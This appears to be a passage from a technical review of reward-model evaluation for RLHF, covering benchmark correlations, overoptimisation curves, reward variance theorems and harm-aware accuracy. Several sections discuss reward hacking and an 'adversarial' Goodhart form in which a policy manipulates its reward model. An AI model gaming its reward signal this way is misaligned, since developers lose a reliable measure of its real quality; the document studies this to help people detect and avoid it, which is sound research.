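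The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were also the best at picking among 16 answers, but they were poor training signals. The highest-scoring one, at 72.6, raised the policy by only 0.4 points, while every reward model in the top row produced a gain of more than 5.

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the policy's result is 0.72. As with the correlations between benchmarks, this comes almost entirely from the worst reward models, one of which left the policy 16 points worse than it had started. Without the three reward models trained on flipped preferences, the correlation is −0.72, because the mismatched reward models score high on the benchmark but produce weak policies. Among the nine matched reward models, it is −0.26, which is too small to distinguish from zero with so few models.

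Choosing a reward model by another benchmark would have worked no better. Among the same 14 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the policy's result is −0.81 for the first RewardBench, −0.72 for both RM-Bench and the checked answers in PPE, and −0.29 for the human votes in PPE, which had predicted the DPO results best.

### Does the reward model have to match the policy?

Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should descend from the same trained model. When trained on both preference mixtures, a reward model built on Tulu led to a policy score of 60.4, while two built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct led to scores of 54.5 and 55.8. When trained only on the Tulu pairs, the reward models built on Tulu led to scores from 59.5 to 60.7, and the one built on Llama led to 56.4. Changing the base model from Tulu to Llama thus lowered the policy's score by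 between 3 and 6 points.

Using different prompts lowered scores less than using a different base model did. Reward models built on Tulu but trained only on the Skywork pairs led to scores of 57.0 and 58.5, about 2 or 3 points below the matched group. This suggests that the base model matters more, but the comparisons include only three reward models built on one other base and two trained on other prompts.

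Both base models come from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B model and differ only in their later training. The researchers couldn't easily test less closely related models together, because their software made it complicated to use a reward model with a different tokenizer from the policy. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a reward model built on a different base, such as Qwen, would have done.

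In other experiments, matching the base model was neither necessary nor sufficient for improving the policy. In the PPE study, InternLM2-7B-Reward improved a Llama policy by 26 Arena points, while a Skywork reward model built on the same version of Llama as the policy gave no improvement. In Ma and colleagues' PPO runs, two InternLM2 reward models more than doubled the score of a small Qwen policy, while the RewardBench 2 leader barely changed it. These experiments used DPO, or PPO without a KL penalty, so they don't refute the result for Tulu, but they make it premature to treat matching base models as a general rule.

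Poor settings for the mismatched reward models could also have produced the gap. Malik and colleagues checked one setting by repeating those runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. They also note earlier work which found that PPO is affected by both reward variance and accuracy, but they did not measure reward variance.

The reported results probably favour weaker reward models, because they include only the best checkpoint from each reward model's PPO run, as measured on the nine evaluations. A policy that improved and then got worse was therefore scored at its peak. Developers who can't measure the quality they care about can't pick the peak as reliably, so an inaccurate reward model may harm their policies more than these figures suggest.

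The nine matched reward models may also have performed almost equally because of the experiment's set-up, in which case the result may not hold for reward models in general. All nine policies started from the same model and trained on the same prompts, and their results are close to those of Tulu's own DPO version. Perhaps the starting model could gain only about 6 points from such training, and a reward model of moderate quality was enough to achieve that. Differences between the reward models might appear with a stronger starting model or harder prompts.

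The evaluations also leave out much of what reward models are used for, because most of the nine have answers that a program can check. Only the PPE study asked people to judge the policies. The policies in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the results apply to much larger models.

### Choosing a reward model by its score

For best-of-N, a RewardBench 2 score is a reasonable basis for a shortlist, but the domain scores deserve more attention than the average. Someone selecting solutions to math problems should look at the Math score, which is consistent with the results of both Malik and colleagues and Wen and colleagues. Even a ten-point advantage can be misleading, so it makes sense to test the top candidates on a few hundred prompts with known answers. This takes little work, because all the candidates can score the same sampled answers and nobody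 has to train a policy.

When a reward model labels preference pairs for DPO, its accuracy on individual human votes is the best-supported guide to how good the policy will be, particularly its accuracy in its weakest categories. This evidence comes from nine policies trained from one base model, and it is strongest for developers whose users and prompts resemble those of Chatbot Arena.

For PPO, a public benchmark score is useful mainly for ruling out bad reward models. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, reward models that scored 42 or less gave worse policies than matched models that scored 50 or more. This boundary is rough because the low-scoring models were all trained on flipped preferences, and a model trained on unflipped preferences might behave differently at the same score. Among the models that scored 50 or more, a higher score was no reason to expect a better policy.

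Malik and colleagues advise developers who plan to use PPO to train their own reward model instead of downloading a high-scoring one. Developers would reuse the high-scoring model's training data and settings, start from their own policy, and train on prompts like those they intend to use. The new model may well score lower on the benchmark, but in the same experiment, the reward models built on Tulu scored lower than those built on Llama and produced better policies.

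## Why can an accurate reward model train a poor policy?

In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the reward models with the highest benchmark scores trained some of the weakest policies. A result like this can arise in at least two ways. A reward model that is right about most answers may badly overrate a few rare ones, and optimisation then pushes the policy towards them. It may also rank answers correctly but score the policy's usual answers so close together that training gets only a weak signal.

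### How selection finds errors

Suppose the quality of a policy's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. This reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. On average, half of the winning answer's score is error, but the answer's quality still rises from 1.25 with best-of-16 sampling to 2.29 with best-of-1,000.

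Now suppose that one answer in 1,000 has a fault that the reward model rewards, so that it scores 10 although its quality is −5. Best-of-16 selects a faulty answer 1.6% of the time, and the average quality is 1.15. With best-of-50, the average quality rises slightly to 1.27. Best-of-1,000 selects a faulty answer 63% of the time, and the average quality drops to −2.3 while the average score rises to 8.0.

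The fault lowers ranking accuracy by only about 0.15 percentage points, because just 0.2% of random pairs contain a faulty answer. A benchmark with 3,000 random pairs would include about six that contain one.

### Gao and colleagues' curves

Overoptimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant to distinguish four forms of it:

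- Regressional: selection favours ordinary noise in the score, as in the first half of the example.
- Extremal: optimisation reaches answers unlike the training data, where the score no longer tracks quality. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may reward length well past the point where it helps.
- Causal: a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative.
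- Adversarial: the policy actively manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for models that can.

For PPO, they found that the gold reward follows the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a smaller β moves the peak further out. Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α hardly changed. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal errors, which would mean that larger reward models are more reliable on unfamiliar answers.

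PPO diverged far more than best-of-N for the same gain, so a safe divergence limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, and PPO's gold reward peaked somewhat higher. Policy size mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

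Accuracy may still matter despite these results. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. However, their reward models shared an architecture and learned from the same gold model, so they may also have made similar rare errors.

One remedy is to collect new labels during training and refit the reward model to the answers the policy now produces. If the curve's coefficients stay the same and the distances add across rounds, refitting k times over a total distance d raises the final gold reward by β · d · log k. Gao and colleagues derived this from their curve but did not test it. The gain comes entirely from the β term, so refitting would not remove the loss from ordinary noise.

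### Later tests of overoptimisation

Overoptimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for PPO also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold reward. The curve had half the error of a quadratic one. Correcting for length during training changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not stop overoptimisation.

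Aouad and colleagues propose a law under which the useful amount of divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The law still fitted well with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking. Its exact form is less certain, because with the smallest proxy and clean labels, a plain logarithm explained 99.0% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.2% for the square root of the logarithm. The experiments used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, so they don't show whether the law holds when a policy is trained.

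In a recent study of creative writing, the more accurate reward models usually produced worse policies. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, first trained a 32-billion-parameter language model to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes. This model, the gold judge, was right on 79% of held-out pairs. They used its verdicts to train smaller generative reward models, some of which reason before picking a winner while others pick one directly. They then used these smaller models to train policies with online DPO, in which a judge keeps comparing new pairs of answers from the policy.

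On human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak on the gold judge's scale, and in five of them the gap clearly exceeded the uncertainty in the ratings. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 Elo points compared with 60. In a separate run, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later checkpoint of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

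The decline after the peak looks like overoptimisation, but Raychev and colleagues did not identify the cause. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned. The gold judge was a verdict-only model from the same Qwen3 family, so it may favour the same kinds of story as the verdict-only judges. A different model compared stories from two of the settings and chose those from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy with the highest gold rating began with the same line, so a high rating from this judge is doubtful evidence of good writing.

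### Reward variance

Overoptimisation appears when training goes too far. A reward model can also fail because training hardly moves the policy at all. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to low reward variance, which for a prompt x and policy π is

Var[r(x, y)] = E[(r(x, y) − r̄)²],

where y is an answer drawn from the policy and r̄ is the average score of such answers. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn at random. Unlike accuracy, it depends on how far apart the scores are and on how often the policy produces each answer.

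The link to training is easiest to see in a policy that chooses among a few complete answers. Each answer i has an adjustable number, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p_i. Without a KL penalty, the gradient of the average score with respect to that logit is

p_i(r_i − r̄).

An answer that the policy rarely produces gets a small gradient however high its score, because its probability p_i is small. A common answer also gets a small gradient if its score r_i is close to the average r̄. The squared length of the whole gradient is the sum of p_i²(r_i − r̄)², which can't exceed the variance of the scores, so the gradient is near zero whenever the variance is.

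### A worked case with three answers

In this example, a policy has three possible answers to a prompt. Reward model A ranks every pair correctly, while reward model B swaps the best and middle answers. The last two columns show the gradient for each logit.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Score from A | Score from B | Push under A | Push under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.007 | −0.248 |
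| Middling | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 | −0.002 | +0.247 |
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.010 | +0.00005 |

Under model A, the two common answers have nearly the same score, so the policy barely learns to choose between them. Training even lowers the middling answer's probability slightly, because its score of 0.01 is below the average of 0.015. The best answer has a high score, but the policy produces it only once in a hundred attempts. Under model B, training immediately shifts probability from the poor answer to the middling one, which also raises the true reward.

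A small step changes the average true reward, ḡ, in proportion to the sum of p_i²(r_i − r̄)(g_i − ḡ), where g_i is the true reward of response i. The sum is 0.00074 under A and 0.0613 under B, so the average true reward initially rises about 83 times faster under B, the less accurate model.

The reward variance is 0.0098 for A and 0.247 for B. Part of this gap is a matter of scale, since B's scores are more spread out. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation reduces the ratio to about 17. The rest of the gap remains because nearly all of A's variance comes from an answer the policy hardly ever gives.

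If training continues in small steps without a KL penalty, which reward model is better depends on when training stops. By the time training with B has raised the middling answer's probability to 90%, training with A has raised the best answer's from 1% to only 1.1%, or to about 2% with rescaled scores. Eventually, though, the policy trained with A reaches the best answer, with a true reward of 1, while the policy trained with B settles on the middling answer, with a true reward of 0.5.

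Best-of-N doesn't have this problem. A perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best of the sampled answers, so no other reward model can do better, as Razin and colleagues also prove. In this example, best-of-16 gives an average true reward of 0.57 with A and 0.50 with B. This difference may help explain why RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-N results better than PPO results.

### Three theorems and their assumptions

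Razin and colleagues' first theorem concerns the average reward variance V of the starting policy over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the expected reward on any prompt by a fixed amount is at least

C · V^(−1/3).

This holds for both the gold reward and the score used in training. The factor C depends on the size of the desired gain, the weight of the KL penalty, the maximum answer length, and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights.

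The theorem covers ordinary language models that choose each token through a softmax. It assumes scores between −1 and 1, exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. The proof shows that the gradient is small at the start and that the higher derivatives are also small, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the lower bound on time only tenfold, but the actual time can be much longer. In theory, the network could also become more responsive during training and partly make up for the low variance.

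The other two theorems assume a tabular policy like the one in the worked case, with a separate logit for every complete answer. Training such a policy on one good answer doesn't make similar answers more likely, the way it would with a neural network.

According to the second theorem, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the gold reward by a given amount, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can do so quickly. The accurate model in this result ranks every answer correctly but gives all likely answers nearly the same score. The inaccurate model scores one good answer much higher than the rest and ranks nearly all other pairs wrongly. If the KL penalty is weak enough, the training time with the inaccurate model is at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting probability of that good answer.

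The theorem doesn't show that accuracy is harmful, because its full version covers almost any two levels of accuracy. At nearly every level, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly.

The third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose one reward model gives the top score only to a good answer Y, another gives it only to a good answer Z, and both give every other answer the lowest score. A policy that often produces Y and almost never Z improves quickly with the first reward model and very slowly with the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often produces Z and almost never Y. This can happen even when the two policies start with the same average gold reward. The same effect could have contributed to the advantage of reward models that shared the policy's base model in the Tulu experiment.

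Multiplying all scores by ten isn't a reliable fix, even though it would raise the variance a hundredfold. Training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. When the true gradient is small, most of that estimate may be noise, and multiplying the scores multiplies the noise too. Razin and colleagues tried scaling the scores in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends as before.

### The Pythia experiment

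To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with the policy-gradient method RLOO. They used the multi-objective reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward. They also trained five Bradley-Terry reward models on pairs labelled by ArmoRM and varied where the answers came from. Some pairs were on-policy, with both answers written by the starting policy. The rest were off-policy, with answers written by other models and taken from the public dataset UltraFeedback.

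The researchers made a sixth reward model by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the training prompts. It ranks every pair as ArmoRM does but gives almost no signal on those prompts. They also trained a policy directly on ArmoRM's scores. They put all the reward models on a common scale by dividing each one's scores by their standard deviation over all prompts and answers.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy (%) | Off-policy accuracy (%) |
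|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Constructed, low variance | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

A public benchmark measures off-policy accuracy because its answers come from models other than the policy being trained. Of the five trained reward models, the one in the fifth row would score highest on such a benchmark, although it is the worst at ranking the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own answers, but their reward models differed in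 label noise rather than in the source of the answers.

After one epoch of training, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.51 with off-policy accuracy and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The constructed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, a policy trained on one of the proxies gained more gold reward than the policy trained on ArmoRM itself.

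Accurate reward models did better when training ran longer. With the proxies, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall. Accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward with less divergence from the starting policy. The headline correlations come from an early stage of training, before overoptimisation has had much effect.

### How much the correlations show

These correlations are based on only six reward models, including the one built to have low variance. With six points, a measured correlation of 0.83 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.98, and a measured correlation of −0.51 is compatible with a true value from about −0.9 to 0.5.

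We also can't tell from the five trained reward models whether variance or on-policy accuracy explains why some of them trained better policies, because the two have a correlation above 0.99 in the table. Only the constructed model has high accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation for on-policy accuracy depends on it. That model's result shows that low variance slows training, as the theory predicts, but not how often ordinary reward models have low variance.

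Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment in four variants with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B. The table gives the correlations with the gain in gold reward after one epoch.

| Setting | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
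| Pythia-1B, different gold model | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different scaling of scores | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Variance alone is a much weaker predictor in the variants than in the main experiment. The combined measure predicts well in all but one variant, where the starting policy had already learned from UltraFeedback answers. As a result, on-policy and off-policy pairs were more alike in that variant, and the five trained reward models had similar variances.

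The evidence is stronger for the reward used in training, which variance should affect most directly. Its correlation with variance was 0.98 in the main experiment and 0.66 to 0.94 in the variants. A faster rise in this reward helps only if the reward model is accurate enough for the gold reward to rise too.

### Different policies, different best reward models

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several policies, again with ArmoRM as the gold reward. The last three columns show the gain in gold reward after two epochs, averaged over three runs. The two policies marked "fine-tuned" had been trained on UltraFeedback answers, and the third is Meta's assistant version of Llama.

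| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

A different reward model performed best for each policy, although the top two for Pythia were too close to rank. The Tulu reward model was the best for one Llama policy, despite scoring 16 points below the leader on RewardBench, and the worst for the other.

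Reward variance alone does not predict which reward model will train the best policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three policies and produced the largest increase in its own score each time, but it never produced the largest gain in gold reward. Its on-policy accuracy was only 64 to 68%, compared with 70 to 76% for the others.

Some of these rankings depend on the training setup. When the researchers used GRPO instead of RLOO, the Tulu reward model lost its lead for the fine-tuned Llama policy, and all four reward models gave gains between 0.27 and 0.29. The choice among these reward models mattered less when the policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at least over two epochs. Gains for that policy ranged only from 0.091 to 0.099, within the variation between runs.

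## What predicts policy quality better than ranking accuracy?

Ranking accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Misordering two answers that the policy would almost never write lowers a reward model's score as much as overrating a bad answer that the policy writes often. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) worked out which mistakes affect policy-gradient training in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* and used the result to design new accuracy measures.

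### Harmless, harmful and helpful errors

In the simplest kind of policy, training changes an answer's logit in proportion to p(r − r̄), the answer's probability times the gap between its score and the policy's average score. Many errors therefore do little harm. An answer that scores below the average loses probability, and how far below hardly matters unless it is really the best answer. An error on an answer that the policy almost never gives also has little effect, because p is close to zero.

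Reward model errors are more serious when they raise the score of a bad answer. If a bad answer gets the highest score, the policy may learn to give it, which is called reward hacking. A bad answer that scores above the average but below the best answer can still slow training, because a policy that often gives it will at first learn to give it even more often.

A reward model's error can help if it lowers the score of a mediocre answer that the policy often gives. The table shows the first training step in one of the paper's simulations. The last two columns give the push on each logit, first with the gold reward and then with a reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1.

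| Answer | Probability | Gold reward | Push with the gold reward | Push with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Bad (each of three) | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the gold reward, the push on the mediocre answer is eight times the push on the best one, and the best answer's probability falls at first. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, so nearly all its answers have the same score and training stalls. With the error, only the best answer's probability rises.

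In the three-answer example in the previous section, overrating the middling answer made the gold reward rise faster at first. The two results are compatible, because moving towards a middling answer quickly produces a small gain but delays reaching the best answer. Which error does more harm depends on how long training runs.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs concern a policy with one prompt and a fixed list of answers. Each answer has a feature vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the policy's weights. Training follows exact gradients in infinitely small steps, without a KL penalty.

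The main theorem also assumes that the feature vectors are orthogonal, so training on one answer doesn't directly change another's logit. If the best answer starts with probability p, training on the gold reward itself takes time at least proportional to p^(−14/13) to reach a nearly optimal gold reward. Training on a reward that scores the mediocre answer lowest takes time at most proportional to 1/p.

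The difference between these times grows without limit as p shrinks, but the ratio of the two bounds grows slowly, doubling only when p falls by a factor of about 8,000. The ratio of the actual times may be larger. The theorem also requires a starting policy that gives the mediocre answer at least 88% of the time, but in the simulations, policies stalled even when they started out giving it 50% of the time.

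The benefit of underrating mediocre answers can disappear when they resemble the best answer. If their feature vectors point in similar directions, training on a mediocre answer also makes the best one more likely, so scoring the mediocre one too low can prevent the policy from ever reaching the best. Good and mediocre answers to a real prompt often have a lot in common, so developers can't count on this benefit.

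The guarantee for rare answers also has limits. Wrongly scored answers are guaranteed to have little effect on the policy only if their probability is below a threshold, which shrinks exponentially with training time. An error that is harmless in a short run may therefore matter in a long one. The guarantee also doesn't apply to best-of-N, which can pick out a rare answer with a high score.

Shang and colleagues also observed stalling in real language models. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to meet two constraints at once, such as starting with a verb and making each word begin with the next letter of the alphabet. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a full point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the half-point reward could lead the policy to learn that one and neglect the other. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy learned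 both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. For some other pairs, the half-point reward worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Developers rarely know an answer's gold reward, so they can't tell for certain whether an error is harmful. They can, however, check whether a wrongly ranked answer scores below the policy's average. Harm-aware accuracy, or HAcc, therefore counts an item as correct not only when the chosen answer scores highest but also when every rejected answer scores below that average:

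highest r(rejected) < max(r(chosen), r̄),

where r̄ is the average score of the policy's own answers to that prompt. Shang and colleagues estimated it from ten samples.

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1 and the rejected one 2. If the policy's average score is 3, HAcc does not count the error, because training would tend to make both answers less likely. If the average is 1.5, HAcc counts the error, because training would favour the rejected answer.

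Both measures also have a version that gives more weight to items whose answers the policy is likely to write. The weight is the product of the answers' probabilities, each adjusted for length so that an item doesn't get less weight just because its answers are long.

If a reward model overrates the policy's own style, r̄ rises, and HAcc by definition misses more of the reward model's errors.

### Four policies and 13 reward models

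To test these measures, Shang and colleagues trained four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters: two Llama, one OLMo and one Qwen. They used RLOO with each of 13 public reward models on about 9,800 prompts from UltraFeedback and repeated each run three times. ArmoRM served as the gold reward. They calculated the accuracy measures on 500 of the training prompts, with ArmoRM's preferences as labels.

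The table gives two figures for each measure, both recalculated from the published results. The first is the Spearman correlation between the measure and the gain in gold reward. The second is regret, the share of the largest gain that a team would lose by training with the reward model that ranks first on that measure.

| Policy | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy | HAcc | Weighted HAcc | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
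|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 / 26% | 0.1 / 26% | 0.3 / 0% | 0.3 / 0% | −0.2 / 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 / 18% | 0.0 / 18% | 0.4 / 0% | 0.3 / 0% | −0.4 / 24% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 / 16% | −0.1 / 16% | −0.2 / 22% | 0.1 / 16% | −0.9 / 25% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 / 3% | 0.3 / 3% | 0.3 / 3% | 0.3 / 3% | 0.2 / 6% |

Selecting by HAcc gave the best reward model for both Llama policies. For the larger one, ordinary accuracy did no better than a random pick, which would have lost about 25% on average. For OLMo, HAcc did worse than both ordinary accuracy and a random pick, which would have lost about 14%.

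The success with Llama rests on very small differences. Selecting by HAcc gave the same reward model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, for both Llama policies. Its lead over the runner-up, the model selected by ordinary accuracy, was 0.4 percentage points (two of 500 prompts) for one policy and 0.8 points (four prompts) for the other. Selecting by HAcc gave GRM-Llama3.2-3B for OLMo too, but only two of the 13 reward models produced a smaller gain.

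HAcc and ordinary accuracy are almost identical for Qwen, a base model without instruction training. The average score of its own answers was probably too low to keep many errors from counting in HAcc. HAcc may therefore add little when the starting policy is weak.

### How often the new measures failed

Shang and colleagues also tried other training prompts, another gold model and a GPT judge that compared each trained policy with its starting version. With the main results, this makes ten comparisons, several of which reuse the same policies. HAcc's correlation with policy quality was never lower than ordinary accuracy's, but it was negative in four of the ten and above 0.5 in only two. One of those two used a Skywork reward model as the gold reward, and five of the 13 reward models under test came from the same series, which probably raised the correlation. With 13 reward models, a measured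 correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.8.

None of the measures clearly predicted the worst outcome. InternLM2-1.8B lowered the smaller Llama policy's gold reward by 1.9, while every other reward model raised it by between 0.35 and 0.46. The GPT judge preferred the resulting answers to the original policy's less than 1% of the time. Yet InternLM2-1.8B had scored 85.0% on HAcc, the same as a Skywork model that worked normally. InternLM2-1.8B also damaged the Qwen policy, but it gave OLMo the largest gain of all 13 reward models. It had also been one of the two best reward models in Ma and colleagues' PPO runs.

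For all four policies, accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted policy quality less well than accuracy on the training prompts. For OLMo the correlation was −0.89, so the reward models that did best on the benchmark generally produced the weakest policies. The researchers had replaced the benchmark's labels with ArmoRM's preferences and left out the Ties domain, so neither the original labels nor the Ties score can explain the result. They attribute the result to the difference in prompts, but the answers also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

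### More answers per prompt

Other researchers have changed the test items instead of how they count errors. Wen and colleagues found that, with a fixed labelling budget, adding answers to each prompt improved the prediction of policy quality more than adding prompts did.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* introduces RewardMATH, a benchmark in which a reward model must find the one correct solution among ten. According to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025), the problems come from the MATH500 test set and the solutions from 14 language models. The first RewardBench used the same problems but paired a human-written correct solution with a faulty one from GPT-4. The human solutions were usually shorter and less detailed, so a reward model could often identify them by style. *AceMath* (2024) reports accuracies above 95% on those pairs, but most reward models scored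 around 30% or lower on RewardMATH, where guessing yields 10%.

The RewardMATH team also optimised policies against reward models trained on different amounts of data, using best-of-N and PPO. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that the optimised policies' performance correlated strongly with RewardMATH scores but only weakly with RewardBench scores. RewardMATH differs from RewardBench in both the number of answers and their style, so the stronger correlation may not come from the number alone. RewardBench 2 has four answers per prompt in most domains and still predicted policy quality poorly in the tests with Llama and OLMo. A benchmark like RewardMATH also needs problems with known solutions, which limits it to subjects where someone can check the answer.

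The choice of statistic can make the agreement between benchmark and best-of-N rankings look stronger. For the six reward models that Ma and colleagues tested, the agreement was 0.92 by NDCG, which gives most weight to the top places, but only 0.26 by Spearman correlation.

### Overoptimisation, calibration and ranked policies

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, also start from the weak relationship between scores on existing benchmarks and the quality of optimised policies. They use the degree of overoptimisation to judge how well a benchmark is designed. Measuring overoptimisation requires a gold reward and optimising a policy against each reward model, so it suits benchmark designers better than a team that wants to avoid extra runs. Kim and colleagues recommend using it as a tool, not as the end goal.

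Calibration is easier to check. A reward model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 73% chance of winning do win 73% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking calibration on the finished system, along with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests. The advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that calibration predicts policy quality. Multiplying all scores by a constant changes a reward model's calibration, but it would not have changed training in the experiments by Shang and colleagues, who rescaled the scores in every batch. Frick and colleagues included confidence measures in PPE, but accuracy on individual votes predicted their results best.

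The Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) requires neither policy training nor a gold reward. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) generate a sequence of policies, each guaranteed to be better than the last, and measure how closely the reward model's preferences between policies agree with that order. In their experiments, PPAC evaluated reward models better than existing metrics did, but they tested it only in gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares, and on continuous control tasks. Applying it to language models would require a way to produce policies whose order of quality is certain.

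The policy a reward model trains reflects both the reward model's quality and the effectiveness of the training. Wang and colleagues object that judging a reward model by that policy confuses the two, but a team about to train a language model cares about the combined result. The reward model InternLM2-1.8B ruined one policy and was the best choice for another, so a score that ignores the policy can't predict both outcomes.

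### A procedure before a training run

The steps below are for a team choosing among several reward models for PPO, RLOO or GRPO. Some steps have stronger evidence than others, and no study has tested the whole sequence.

1. Include a reward model built on the policy's own starting model. This has moderate support from the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, which covered only one family of models. A low public score is not enough to rule a candidate out. RM-Gemma-2B scores 30.6 on RewardBench 2, yet it produced the second-largest gain for two of the four policies in the tests by Shang and colleagues.

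2. Take several hundred prompts from the planned training set and label a few answers to each. Accuracy on training prompts predicted the gain better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 for all four policies, although the correlations were still weak. The support for using more than two answers per prompt comes mainly from Wen and colleagues, who found a small improvement.

3. Sample about ten answers to each prompt from the starting policy, score them with every candidate, and calculate HAcc as well as ordinary accuracy. The evidence for HAcc is mixed. Candidates that differ by only a few prompts should count as tied.

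4. Use the same samples to check reward variance, and be wary of a candidate that gives nearly all of the policy's answers the same score. Theory and a small experiment support this as a warning sign, but not as a way to rank the candidates.

5. Read the answers that each candidate scores highest, and look for padding, flattery, needless refusals and confident mistakes. Reward models have known biases towards several of these, but whether this kind of reading predicts the outcome of training is untested.

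6. Run a short pilot with the two or three best candidates, and have people or an unrelated judge compare the results with the starting policy. A pilot would probably reveal a collapse like the one with InternLM2-1.8B. It is less reliable for choosing between candidates that both work, because in Razin and colleagues' experiments some less accurate reward models led early and fell behind later. The team should therefore save checkpoints and repeat the comparison during the full run.

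## What does the Bradley-Terry model assume, and when does it fail?

The tests described so far take the form of the reward model as given. The usual form, a single score fitted with the Bradley-Terry rule, rests on three assumptions:

- Each answer to a prompt has one score, whatever other answer people compare it with.
- The odds that a judge picks one answer over another depend only on the difference between their scores.
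- The judges form one population, so their disagreements are random variation around shared scores.

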